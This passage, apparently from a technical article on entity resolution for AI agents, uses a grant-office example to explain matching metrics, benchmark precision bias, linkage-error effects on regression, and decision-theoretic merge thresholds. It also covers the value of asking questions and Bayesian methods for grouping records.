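| Work with business customers' records | 60.8% | 66.4% | 78.4% |
| Work with individual customers' records | 60.9% | 67.3% | 75.2% |
| Answering questions from large datasets | 52.0% | 55.0% | 64.6% |

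These are real improvements, and a version that stopped after the first round did substantially worse. One repair shows where the improvements came from. An early ontology for trip planning gave each hotel a price and a room type, but not a minimum stay or a maximum number of guests. The ontology was consistent, so a logic program would not reject it, but the agent could book a cheap hotel that wouldn't accept the group. The judge found and added the two missing fields. Plans still failed, and the judge traced the failures to a search function that didn't use the new fields.

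So the repairs depended on the scores, which came from outside the agent's model. Zhang and colleagues say their system needs a reliable way to evaluate tasks. A benchmark has one because its designers have already worked out what counts as a valid trip. The grant office has none unless somebody finds out which families live where.

*EvoOntology* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a signal matters. The system also proposes changes to its own ontology, but keeps a change only if it raises the agent's score on a separate set of validation questions by a set margin. On a test that involves researching company filings, four models averaged 69.5 percent with no ontology, 81.8 percent with the first version, and 89.5 percent after the repairs. When the researchers accepted every proposed change without testing it, the average was 78.3 percent, lower than with the first version.

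However, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a truer ontology. Chong and colleagues started all four models from the same ontology, and each ended up with a different one. No two shared more than 62 percent of their terms, although some terms with different names may mean the same thing. Models also scored at least 5.7 points lower with another model's ontology than with their own. The process seems to select for whatever helps a particular model answer the validation questions, which may include workarounds for that model's habits.

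A loop with no outside score is riskier. Salovsky and Gorshkova's design extracts facts from the language model's own answers and adds them to the ontology if they pass structural and logical checks. If the model once generates the statement that r3 belongs to the Riveras, the statement fits the ontology and could be added. The next time the agent looks up the household, it will find its own guess recorded as a fact. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that agents propose changes to an ontology and that automated tests and people decide whether to accept them.

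Even a good outside score reveals only the errors that its test cases involve. In the hotel example, OaK identifies hotels by name alone, and its rule for removing duplicates treats two hotels with the same name as one. If Boston and Denver each had a Grand Hotel, the system would merge them, and the logic program would find no contradiction. A judge could discover the mistake if a training trip failed because of it. If no training trip went to either city, the system would freeze the ontology with the two hotels still merged.

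## Measuring an entity model by the goal it serves

Once people have worked out the true grouping for enough records, for example by learning that the two Grand Hotels are in different cities, they can score the agent's list against it. The usual scores come from database research and don't depend on what the agent will do with the list, so a list with a better score can do more damage than one with a worse score.

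### What each score counts

Most scores compare pairs of records. Let T be the set of pairs that really belong together, and P the set of pairs that the agent has put together. The standard definitions, as given by Binette, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems*, are:

precision = |T ∩ P| / |P|

recall = |T ∩ P| / |T|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

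The six grant records contain four true pairs: r1 with r2, and the three pairs among r4, r5 and r6. An agent that merges A with B claims six pairs, including all four true ones, so it has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80. An agent that splits r6 from C claims only two pairs. Both are true, but it misses the other two, so it has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

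The merged list has the higher F1 score. But an agent that uses it leaves household B without a grant, while an agent that uses the split list pays every household and overspends by 500 dollars.

Pairwise scores give the most weight to things with many records. B has one record, so it has no true pairs. A company with 100 records has 4,950 true pairs. Splitting that company's records into two equal groups loses 2,500 of them, as many as splitting 2,500 households that have two records each.

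B-cubed scores start with the precision and recall of each record. Precision is the share of the record's assigned group that belongs with it, and recall is the share of its true group that the agent has put with it. The usual version averages these over all records. Binette and colleagues average within each real entity first and then across entities, so a household with one record counts as much as a company with 100.

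Exact-group scores count only groups that are completely right. Purity is the share of records that belong with the majority of their group. False merges lower purity but false splits don't, so an agent could get a perfect score by listing every record as a separate household. Menestrina, Whang and Garcia-Molina (2010) propose generalized merge distance, which measures how many splits and merges it takes to turn one grouping of the records into another, with the user setting the weight of each.

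| | A merged with B | r6 split from C | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise F1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B-cubed F1, averaged over records | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| B-cubed F1, averaged over households | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Exact-group F1 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Purity | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Merge distance, at a cost of 1 per repair | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Households with no grant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Households with two grants | 0 | 1 | 1 |

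The merged list does better on pairwise F1, the split list does better on three of the other measures, and the two lists tie on two. Menestrina and colleagues found that the common measures often rank the same systems differently, so this kind of disagreement isn't limited to tiny examples.

Merge distance is the easiest of these measures to adapt to a goal. If the office gives undoing a false merge a weight of 4 and undoing a false split a weight of 1, the three lists score 4, 1 and 5. But with fixed weights, falsely merging two rich households counts as much as falsely merging two that can't pay their rent.

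### Why benchmark scores look too good

True matches are rare among all possible pairs, so finding them by checking pairs at random is slow. In one test dataset that Binette and colleagues use, a reviewer would have to check about 50,000 pairs to find one true match.

Developers therefore often test on a benchmark, a smaller set of records whose correct matches are already known. Benchmarks tend to overstate precision, because the number of possible false matches grows with the square of the number of records.

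Suppose a city has a million records, two for each of 500,000 people. A loose matching system finds every true pair but wrongly matches one in a million pairs of records that belong to different people. A strict system finds only 90 percent of the true pairs and wrongly matches one in 100 million such pairs. Developers test both systems on a benchmark of 1,000 people.

| | F1 on the benchmark | Precision in the full database | F1 in the full database |
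|---|---|---|---|
| Loose system | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Strict system | 0.947 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The loose system makes about two false matches on the benchmark, which has about two million pairs. The full database has about 500 billion pairs, and the system makes 500,000 false matches there, as many as there are true ones. Based on the benchmark, the developers would choose the loose system and get a list in which half the claimed pairs are wrong.

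Something similar happens with real data. PatentsView is a public database that identifies which US patents have the same inventor. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022) tested the simple way of computing precision on a benchmark and found that the result was almost always close to 100 percent, whatever the true precision. With a corrected method, PatentsView's estimated precision was 79 percent on one existing benchmark and 91 percent on another. The benchmarks cover different periods, so the gap may be real.

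A benchmark can also leave out the records that would expose an error. If the grant office tested its agent only on the records of A and C, the merged list would get a perfect score, because r3 wouldn't be in the test. Binette and colleagues warn of the same mistake in measuring accuracy for one group of people. Developers who first delete everyone else's records can't see false matches between that group and the rest.

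### Sampling whole entities

Binette and colleagues' remedy is to sample entities from the full database. A reviewer picks a record at random and looks at the group the system assigned it to. The reviewer removes any records that don't belong, then searches the whole database for any that are missing. This produces one complete and correct group. In a database of 1,000,010 records, a group of ten establishes 45 pairs of records that belong together and rules out 10 million pairs that don't.

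A record's claimed partners are the other records in its assigned group, and its true partners are the other records of the same entity. Correct partners are both. If the reviewer draws records at random, the formulas for pairwise scores reduce to

precision ≈ average correct partners / average claimed partners

recall ≈ average correct partners / average true partners

In the merged grant list, the six records have two claimed partners each, for a total of 12. Eight are correct, so precision is again 0.67. A reviewer who drew r3 would find that both of its claimed partners were wrong.

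A randomly sampled record is more likely to come from a household with many records. To estimate a score that counts every household equally, the reviewer has to weight each sampled household by one divided by its number of records. Binette and colleagues give weighted formulas for the pairwise, exact-group and B-cubed scores, so the reviewer can use one sample to estimate all three for any number of competing systems.

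A test of the method on PatentsView used a sample of 400 inventors. Estimated precision was generally lower than recall, although the PatentsView team had aimed for the opposite. Many false merges joined people with the same name despite other details suggesting they were different people. False splits often came from abbreviated middle names, hyphens, or first and last names in a different order. F1 differed by about 5 percent between inventors whose names suggested an Asian or Pacific Islander background and other inventors, though the estimate is uncertain.

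The reviewer needs a fairly large sample. In a simulation where the true precision was 91 percent, the estimate was typically off by 4.7 percentage points with 200 sampled entities and by 2.4 points with 800. Some samples of 200 contained no missed matches, and for those the formulas gave a recall of 100 percent with no uncertainty, although the true recall was 97 percent.

Even a large sample won't reveal every error. If nothing in the database distinguishes A from B, the reviewer may merge them too. Reviewers who start from the system's groups might also accept too many of them. Because the method samples records, it can't find a household that has no record. The grant office would need another source, such as home visits, to estimate how many households it has missed.

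### Comparing two lists when nobody knows the truth

Often nobody has time to resolve hundreds of entities by hand, and the agent's developers only want to know how an update changed the list. *Case Count Metric for Comparative Analysis of Entity Resolution Results* (Talburt, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) sorts every group in the old list into one of four cases. The last column of the table below applies these cases to a goal of one grant per household.

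| Case | What happened to the old group | Possible effect on grants |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The new list has exactly the same group | None |
| Merged | The whole group is now part of a larger one | Someone loses a grant |
| Partitioned | Its records now form several smaller groups, with no outside records | Someone gets an extra grant |
| Overlapping | Its records are in several groups, at least one of which includes outside records | Either or both |

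In one test, Talburt and colleagues took 1,000 artificial records and changed the threshold for accepting a match. At their usual setting of 0.67, the system formed 255 groups. Raising the threshold to 0.77 split 105 of those groups and increased the total to 451. Lowering it to 0.57 merged 179 of the original groups and reduced the total to 108. At 500 dollars per group, the grant office would pay an extra 98,000 dollars with the higher threshold.

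A second test compared two systems on descriptions of industrial parts. Both systems sorted 100 records into 80 groups, so a developer who looked only at the total would have seen no difference. But only 45 of the first system's groups were the same in the second. Another 23 were merged into larger groups, six were split into smaller ones, and six partly overlapped with the second system's groups. Similarly, the grant agent with two errors paid the expected total of 1,500 dollars, but to the wrong households.

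As Talburt and colleagues point out, the counts show what changed but not which list is better. A reviewer can still use them to decide where to look. An office that worries most about unpaid households could check the merged and overlapping groups first. It would miss any error that both lists share, because the group would be unchanged.

### From wrong links to wrong conclusions

An agent may also use matched records to learn something it then applies to everyone. Suppose it links a file of household sizes to a file of food bills to set grants that cover the cost of food. It fits a straight line to the data, and the slope is the extra cost of each additional person.

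The slope is the covariance of size and cost divided by the variance of size. A wrong link pairs one household's size with a stranger's food bill. If the wrong links are random, such pairs add nothing to the covariance on average, but the variance of size stays the same. So if a share q of the links is wrong,

estimated slope ≈ (1 − q) × true slope

When 20 percent of the links are wrong, a slope of 2 becomes 1.6. Statisticians have known about this effect since a 1965 paper by Neter, according to *Estimation in exponential family Regression based on linked data* (2020).

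In the food example, the agent would estimate that each extra person costs 160 dollars when the true cost is 200 dollars. The fitted line still passes through the average household, so the total budget would be right. But if the average household has three members, the agent would give a family of six 120 dollars too little and a person living alone 80 dollars too much.

Missed links cause a different problem. Kamat and Gutman (2024), in *Analysis of Linked Files*, explain that some groups are harder to link than others and so drop out of the analysis. For example, families who move often might be missing from the linked file, and the agent would then set everyone's grants using only the bills of families who rarely move.

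Errors are rarely random, and when they aren't, the simple formula can be far off in either direction. In *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis*, Bukke and Slawski (2025) simulated data with a true slope of −1 in which about 30 percent of the links were wrong, mostly for records with low values of the predictor. The formula predicts a slope of −0.70, but the average estimate was about −0.88. The wrong links biased the estimate less than the formula predicts because they mostly swapped similar records. Even so, the 95 percent confidence interval missed the true slope in all 1,000 simulated analyses.

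They then took 1,000 people from an Italian survey and scrambled some of the links. Before the scrambling, the slope relating income in 2008 to income in 2010 was 0.81. The table compares the formula with what an analyst would find by ignoring the errors, and with the result of a correction that Bukke and Slawski propose.

| Wrong links | Slope predicted by the formula | Slope when ignoring errors | Slope after correction |
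|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 15% | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

The sudden drop at 50 percent probably has to do with which links were wrong. In the settings Bukke and Slawski list, wrong links in the first three tests were more common among people with incomes near the median. In the last test, they were more common among people with unusually high or low incomes, who have the most influence on a slope. The analyses that ignored the errors also used a method that gives outliers less weight, so they aren't an exact test of the formula.

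The correction treats each link as possibly wrong and estimates how likely that is. It helped a great deal when 30 or 50 percent of the links were wrong, but made the estimate worse when only 5 or 15 percent were. An agent would therefore need to estimate its error rate roughly, perhaps from a sample of resolved entities, before deciding whether to use the correction.

Uneven errors can also create false differences between groups. In another simulation by Bukke and Slawski, about 22 percent of the links were wrong, mostly in one of two groups. The estimated slope stayed close to its true value of −1.5 in the well-linked group, but shrank from −0.5 to about −0.3 in the other. If a matching system handles some families' names badly, an agent could conclude that income or family size matters less for those families, only because their records are harder to match.

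### Counting people who voted twice

Some US politicians worry about people who vote twice in the same election, and voter files seem to contain many of them. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) studies the 2012 presidential election, in which about three million pairs of vote records had the same first name, last name and date of birth. States consistently report no other details about each registration, so many of these pairs could belong to two different people.

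Such coincidences are more common than they seem. Suppose 100 voters born in 1970 are called Maria Garcia. They form 4,950 pairs, and if each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday, about 13.6 pairs will share one. If the voter file shows 15 such pairs, only 1.4 need another explanation. Let n be the number of vote records with the same name and birth year, m the number of pairs with the same birthday, and s the probability that two different people in the group share a birthday. Then

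estimated double voters = (m − s × n(n − 1)/2) / (1 − s)

Goel and colleagues added up this estimate over every combination of name and birth year. Birthdays aren't evenly spread, so they didn't assume that s is 1/365. More people are born on weekdays, and women named June are often born in June. Allowing for such patterns lowered the estimate by about a quarter. Changes in the popularity of names matter even more, because they mean that people with the same name tend to be of similar age. An earlier method that overlooked this would have given an estimate of about 200,000 double votes from the same records, roughly ten times as many.

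The researchers left out seven states with unreliable records, along with everyone whose listed birthday was the first of a month, since officials sometimes enter that date when they don't know the real one. The remaining 104 million vote records contained 763,133 matching pairs. Goel and colleagues estimate that 21,724 of these were double votes, so treating every match as a double vote would have a precision of less than 3 percent. Scaling up to all 129 million voters, they estimate that about 33,000 people, or one in 4,000, voted twice.

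Even that estimate may be too high, because poll workers and clerks make mistakes. In 2004, the mother of Charles Jeter, later a state legislator, signed the poll book next to her son's old registration in South Carolina. Because he had voted in North Carolina, he appeared to have voted twice. If clerks wrongly marked 1.3 percent of unused registrations as used, and missed real votes at the same rate, that would explain nearly all of the apparent double votes. Goel and colleagues checked poll books in 47 Philadelphia precincts and found that about 1 percent of unused registrations had been wrongly marked this way. If the whole country were like Philadelphia, which the researchers caution it may not be, the estimate would fall to about one double voter in 13,000.

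They also tested their model against data from Crosscheck, a group of states that compared their voter lists. Crosscheck had sent Iowa 100,140 pairs of registrations that matched on name and date of birth. For 34,900 pairs, both states knew the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number. Among those pairs, when both registrations had a vote recorded, the digits agreed 0.5 percent of the time, compared with the 0.6 percent the model had predicted.

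Crosscheck recommended that states cancel the older registration when the digits and middle names also agreed. Indiana told local officials to cancel an older Indiana registration that matched one in another state on name and date of birth alone. The Iowa data show how such a rule would affect the 25,987 pairs whose digits agreed, meaning both registrations almost certainly belonged to one person.

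| Which registration had a vote in 2012 | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 7 |
| Only the older one | 2,542 |
| Only the newer one, or the dates were unclear | 9,430 |
| Neither | 14,008 |

Canceling the older registration could have prevented seven double votes and impeded 2,542 legitimate ones, or 363 for each double vote. Goel and colleagues put the ratio at about 300. The ratio can't be precise with only seven double votes, and the same calculation for 2014 gives 224. They argue that even if double voting were five to ten times as common, the rule would still impede more legitimate votes than it prevented double votes.

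Nearly all of these matches were correct, so better matching wouldn't solve the problem. The rule goes wrong when it picks which of a person's two records to keep. Someone who leaves a state and later returns may vote under the older registration, and some states update the registration date after any change while others don't.

False matches make the rule worse. In 8,913 other pairs, the digits differed, so the registrations almost certainly belonged to two people. If officials matched on name and date of birth alone, they would also cancel the registrations of 3,154 people in these pairs who had voted legitimately. With these people included, the rule would impede more than 800 votes for each double vote it prevented.

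### Adding up the cost of errors

The voting study compares two kinds of error by what they do to voters, which none of the standard scores can do. The same idea works for any list and any goal. For each possible error e, let P(e) be its probability and C(e) its cost under the goal:

expected cost = sum over all errors of P(e) × C(e)

Suppose a cautious system and a loose one each produce a list of 1,000 households. On average, the cautious system makes 10 false merges and 60 false splits, and the loose one makes 40 false merges and 10 false splits. The costs in the table are invented, based on $2,000 of harm for each missed grant and $10,000 for each protected household whose water is cut off.

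| Goal | Cost of a false merge | Cost of a false split | Cautious system | Loose system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay each household one grant | $2,000 | $500 | $50,000 | $85,000 |
| Send each household one leaflet | $1 | $1 | $70 | $50 |
| Never cut off these households' water | $50 | $10,000 | $600,500 | $102,000 |

The office should use the cautious system for grants and the loose one for leaflets and water. It could not make both choices by comparing the systems on a single accuracy score. Evaluators could likewise weight an agent's wrong-target rate by task, since emailing the wrong Alex usually does less harm than deleting the wrong customer's account.

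Someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error, and people will disagree. An official who supports the voter purge could argue that a double vote does more harm than an impeded one, but to use the measure, the official must at least say how much more. On the 2012 figures, the rule is worthwhile only if preventing one double vote is worth impeding 363 legitimate ones.

The harms of individual errors also don't always add up to the total harm. If an agent merges the records of three households into one, two households miss out on a grant, but if it merges two records of one household with a record of another, only one household does. An evaluator can avoid this problem by running the agent's planned actions on both the sampled true groups and the agent's list, then measuring the difference in outcomes.

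Rare errors that do serious harm are the hardest to measure. If one household in 1,000 has a second entry that lacks its protection, a random sample of 400 households has about a 67 percent chance of including none of them, which would make the estimated harm zero. With Binette and colleagues' formulas, reviewers can sample some entities more often than others if they adjust the weights to match. The office could therefore check a large share of the households that depend on medical devices and only a few of those that are just due a leaflet.

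## Acting while unsure which things are the same

The costs of a missed household and a duplicate grant are also useful before the agent has settled on a list. In the examples so far, the agent chose one grouping of the records and planned as if it were true. It could instead keep several possible groupings, give each a probability, and work out what each action would cost under each one:

expected loss of an action = sum over all groupings of P(grouping) × loss if that grouping is true

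The agent then takes the action with the lowest expected loss, without having to decide which grouping is right.

### Whether r3 gets a grant

Suppose the agent is sure about the other five records, but r3 could be either a separate household or a third record of household A. Let p be the probability that it belongs to A. If the agent merges r3 into A, it sends r3 no grant, which does $2,000 of harm if r3 was a separate household. If it keeps r3 separate and pays it, the office wastes $500 if r3 was A all along. So

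expected loss of merging = 2,000 × (1 − p)

expected loss of keeping separate = 500 × p

Merging is better when 2,000 × (1 − p) < 500 × p, which simplifies to p > 0.8. The table shows the choice at p = 0.7.

| | If r3 belongs to A (70%) | If r3 is separate (30%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | $0 | $2,000 | $600 |
| Keep separate | $500 | $0 | $350 |

The agent should pay r3 even though the most probable grouping puts r3 in household A. If it planned as though that grouping were certain, it would lose an extra $250 on average.

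The merge threshold is the loss from a false merge divided by the sum of the losses from a false merge and a missed merge. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) derives this threshold for linking two files, and raises it when the record might match someone else instead. *Bayesian alignment using hierarchical models, with applications in protein bioinformatics* also shows that only the ratio of the losses matters, so doubling both leaves a threshold of 0.8 unchanged.

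### Why one cleaned database can't suit every goal

The threshold changes with what the office wants to do, even though the probability that r3 belongs to A stays the same. This table is based on the invented costs from the comparison of the cautious and loose systems, and on the assumption that A is on the list of households whose water must stay on.

| Goal | Cost of a false merge | Cost of a false split | Merge if p is above | Best choice at p = 0.7 |
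|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay each household one grant | $2,000 | $500 | 0.8 | Keep separate |
| Send each household one leaflet | $1 | $1 | 0.5 | Merge |
| Never cut off A's water | $50 | $10,000 | 0.005 | Merge |

Whoever cleans the database must either merge r3 or leave it separate, and each choice is wrong for at least one of these goals. If the office cleaned its records for a leaflet campaign and later used them for grants, r3 would get no grant. Binette and Steorts note that people weigh the tradeoffs in entity resolution differently depending on its purpose. If the database stored p instead, the office could apply a different threshold for each goal. Storing p matters only for doubtful records, because all three goals agree on whether to merge when p is 0.99 or 0.001.

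Sometimes the agent can act correctly without resolving the doubt. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* gives the example of a record for "John Doe", born in 1990, that could match John M., John H. or John G. Doe, all born that year. Suppose the record belongs to one of them, and each is equally likely. If the penalty is one point for a missed match and two for a link to the wrong man, the best definite answer is "no match", even though the record does match one of them. But an agent that owes each man a grant doesn't need to know whose record it is. All three are already getting a grant, so the extra record shouldn't lead to a fourth.

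### What an answer is worth

At p = 0.7, the agent's best choice has an expected loss of $350. If someone could tell it for certain whether r3 belongs to A, it would choose correctly either way and lose nothing. A certain answer is therefore worth up to $350. In general,

value of asking = expected loss of the best action now − expected loss of the best action after the answer

This applies the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). The agent should ask when the value of the information outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

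The value is highest at the merge threshold, where it reaches $400, and falls toward zero as the agent becomes more certain. If a phone call costs the office $50, the agent should call when p is between 0.1 and 0.975. It should pay r3 without calling if p is lower, and merge without calling if p is higher. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* proves that a rule of this form is best when leaving a record undecided carries a fixed penalty. *Multifile Partitioning for Record Linkage and Duplicate Detection* (2021) adds a similar option of leaving records undecided to methods that group records from several files.

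The confidence gate from the office tests depends only on how well each target fits, so it would treat a grant and a leaflet alike. At p = 0.9, a fully reliable answer is worth $200 for the grant and 10 cents for the leaflet. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it takes the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

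An answer is worth less if it might be wrong. If a clerk gives the right answer about r3 90 percent of the time, the agent's expected loss after asking is $95, so the answer is worth $255. If the clerk is right only 60 percent of the time, the answer is worth nothing, because the agent should pay r3 whatever the clerk says. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves a rule for cases where both mistakes cost the same and the answer is equally likely to be wrong in either direction. The agent should ask if its own chance of error exceeds the chance of a wrong answer plus the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mistake.

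### Choosing which question to ask

A large database has far more doubtful matches than anyone can check. Jeffery, Franklin and Halevy (2008), in *Pay-as-you-go User Feedback for Dataspace Systems*, rank them by the value of a certain answer. In their example, a database of university colors may use "red" and "cardinal" for the same color, with a probability of 0.8. A search for "red" finds one of the three relevant entries, and a search for "cardinal" finds the other two. With importance weights of 0.9 and 0.5 for the two searches, the value of confirming the match is

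0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 1/3) + 0.5 × 0.8 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.61

If nobody ever searched for either color, the value would be zero.

They tested this on listings from Google Base, a site where people described items in their own words. In the simpler of two datasets, confirming 20 percent of the proposed matches in this order brought search quality to 95 percent of the maximum. Reaching that level took 80 percent of the matches in random order, and 75 percent when they were ranked by how many entries they affected, regardless of the searches. The test used only correct answers, but real users would sometimes make mistakes.

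*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that current language models aren't good at choosing such questions. It tested four models on 43 planning tasks, such as routes and staff schedules, in which a simulated operator knew facts missing from the records. A solver calculated how much each fact could affect the plan. For many useful facts, there was a similar fact that made no difference. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline affected the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline didn't.

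Three of the four models regularly asked questions before submitting their first plan, and they learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the look-alike facts that didn't. The fourth asked almost no questions. Depending on the model, 58 to 98 percent of first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5 to 28 percent when the models had all the facts from the start. None of the tasks involved finding duplicate records, but an agent with the same weakness could waste its questions on households that don't qualify for a grant.

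The value of a question also depends on what else the agent knows. In the vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on rides made no difference to an agent that knew only the records, but it mattered to one that knew all the other missing facts. An agent that values each question separately could therefore skip one that matters only in combination with others. Jeffery and colleagues accept this risk and treat each match as if it were the only uncertain one, which keeps their calculation manageable.

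### Where the probabilities come from

The Fellegi-Sunter weights can produce a probability for each pair of records, but the probabilities for different pairs may contradict each other. Bayesian entity resolution instead assigns probabilities to complete groupings of the records, so these contradictions can't arise. Marchant, Rubinstein and Steorts (2023), in *Bayesian Graphical Entity Resolution using Exchangeable Random Partition Priors*, want the whole distribution over groupings so that later analyses can account for the uncertainty.

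*Identity Uncertainty and Citation Matching* (Pasula, Marthi and colleagues, 2002) is an early example. Citeseer, a search engine for research papers, had mistakenly treated about 1,000 citations of AI textbooks by Russell and Norvig as citations of more than 100 different books. The paper models each citation as the result of someone picking a paper and then writing down its authors and title, perhaps with abbreviations and typing errors. The model gives a probability for the observed citations under any way of grouping them by paper.

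Their program starts with one grouping of the citations and repeatedly proposes a change, such as randomly redistributing the citations in two groups. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes each grouping appear, in the long run, in proportion to its probability. If 700 of 1,000 sampled groupings put r3 with A, p is about 0.7. On four sets of 295 to 514 citations, the program got 93 to 97 percent of the groups exactly right, while a simpler method that compared phrases got 79 to 94 percent.

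*BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a general language for models like this, in which the number of things is unknown. *Introduction to BLOG Syntax* (Milch, 2007) gives the example of someone who repeatedly draws a ball from an urn, notes its color, and puts it back. Each ball is equally likely to be blue or green, and the observer gets the color right 80 percent of the time. If the urn held exactly six balls, the chance that two draws were the same ball would be 17 percent before the observer looked at the colors. It would rise to 21 percent if both looked blue and fall to 11 percent if the colors looked different. In Milch's example, the observer doesn't know how many balls there are, so the draws also provide evidence about the number.

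Another of Milch's examples is a model for tracking aircraft by radar, which allows for aircraft that produce no blip. A similar model could include households that have no records. The agent couldn't pay them, but it could estimate how many there are and whether sending someone to look is worthwhile.

Robotics researchers have combined such models with planning. *First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2014) describes a planner that can handle cases where a robot sees a new object and picks it up. In *Tru-POMDP* (2025), a language model suggests which objects an instruction might refer to, where they should go, and where they might be now. It gives each suggestion a confidence score, and a planner then looks for the best next action, taking all the suggestions into account.

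### Too many groupings

The six grant records can form 203 different groupings. Ten records can form 115,975, and 20 can form about 52 trillion, so an agent can't check every grouping. Similarly, *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) concludes that a robot can't keep exact probabilities for which objects matter to its task and where they are.

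Sampling doesn't always solve the problem. Kim, Kaplan and Koslovsky (2026), in *A Comprehensive Bayesian Approach to Entity Resolution for Data with Multiple Truths*, tried to find the people who had taken part in two Italian household surveys, with 38,255 records in all. On the full data, their sampler hadn't converged after 644 hours. A faster approximation finished in 83 hours with an F1 of only 0.19. Working on each of Italy's 20 regions separately raised this to 0.25. The task was unusually hard because the seven fields they used, such as sex, birthplace and income, didn't include names.

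The grant agent rarely needs the full distribution. If it is sure of everything except r3, it needs to consider only two groupings. In a larger database, it could limit the calculation to records that are both doubtful and relevant to the goal.

### Probabilities that are wrong

The threshold of 0.8 is useful only if p is roughly right. Suppose the agent calculates p as 0.7 and keeps records like r3 separate, but they actually belong to the other household 90 percent of the time. Keeping them separate then costs $450 per record on average, while merging them would cost $200. If the true rate were 50 percent, keeping them separate would still be the right choice. Errors in p therefore matter most when they put it on the wrong side of the threshold.

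A model's assumptions can cause large errors. Kim and colleagues tested a version of their model that assumed each person's education, income and home value stay the same. If someone earned a degree between surveys, this version treated one of the two answers as a mistake. It found almost none of the true matches and did worse than a version that ignored those three fields. The version that allowed for real changes did best.

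Pasula and colleagues assumed in their model that people make typing errors independently. But authors often copy citations from each other, so the same unusual error appears in several papers. The model counted the repeated error as evidence of a separate book. A city could have the same problem if two departments copied a misspelled surname from one application form.

Some Bayesian methods start by treating every assignment of records to entities as equally likely. Marchant and colleagues note that this is a strong assumption about how many entities there are, even though it looks neutral. If each of 1,000 records is equally likely to describe any of 1,000 possible households, then before anyone looks at the data, it is almost certain that between 600 and 665 households have a record. Marchant and colleagues use more flexible starting assumptions, and their model usually had the highest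 F1 of the three they compared.

Matching software often produces scores that only look like probabilities. In Jeffery and colleagues' data, a correct match between two descriptions of car stereos scored 0.91 and an incorrect one scored 0.92. They track how often users confirm matches in each range of scores and use that rate as the probability. An agent can't do this if none of its matches have ever been checked.

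If nobody trusts the probabilities, the agent could choose the action with the least bad worst case, which is how Tang and colleagues value missing facts. For r3, that means paying the grant, since the office can then lose at most $500 instead of $2,000. But the same reasoning applies to every doubtful pair. An agent unsure about all six records would merge none of them and send out six grants.

### Kinds of thing that no grouping includes

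Suppose r3 describes a shop. The agent has considered only whether r3 belongs to household A or is a separate household, so its probabilities for these two possibilities add up to one even though both are false. Asking the clerk whether r3 belongs to household A makes the error worse, because the clerk truthfully answers no and the agent becomes certain that r3 is a separate household. The shop then gets a grant.

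More data won't fix this. In Milch's language, the programmer has to declare every type of thing in advance, so none of the program's possible worlds contains an undeclared type. Pasula and colleagues likewise assume that each thing's type is already known. The radar example, which allows for false blips that no aircraft caused, suggests a partial remedy. The office could include the possibility that a record describes no household, and have the agent ask "What does r3 describe?" That would keep the shop from getting a grant, though the agent still wouldn't know what to do with a kind of thing it has no category for.

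### Reversible merges

Making mistakes easy to undo often takes less work than calculating probabilities for everything. Jeffery and colleagues describe two ways to record that "Cal" and "Berkeley" are the same university. The system can replace one name with the other throughout the database, or it can leave the data alone and list the match in a separate table. They suggest the table partly because replacing names can be slow. The table also makes the merge reversible. If someone later links "Berkeley" to "City of Berkeley", the system will treat the university and the city as one thing, but deleting one row of the table separates them again.

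The grant office could likewise store its household assignments separately from the six source records. When a lease shows that r3 describes a separate household, the agent can change one assignment. If it has also logged which payments were based on the old assignment, it can see that the household in r3 is owed a grant.

The merge threshold also depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. Suppose 80 percent of wrongly merged households complain and get their grant late, with the delay causing $200 of harm to each, and the rest never get it. The expected cost of a false merge falls from $2,000 to 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 2,000 = $560, and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.53. At p = 0.7, the agent should now merge r3 and wait to see whether anyone complains. But if only 20 percent complain, the threshold is 0.77 and the agent should still pay r3. Families who have never heard of the grant won't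 complain, so the office could easily overestimate how many of its mistakes it will hear about.

Reversing a merge corrects only the list. The office can restore r3 as a separate household in a second, but the household will still have gone a week without water. For leaflets, keeping the source records is probably enough protection. Before the agent takes an action that can't be reversed, the office still has to estimate p or ask someone.

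## How people correct entity models

Statistical agencies were asking people to settle doubtful matches between records long before AI agents existed, a practice they call clerical review. Fellegi and Sunter's 1969 theory gives each pair of records a weight. A program links the pairs whose weight is above an upper cut-off, rejects those below a lower one, and leaves the rest to a clerk.

### Setting the two cut-offs

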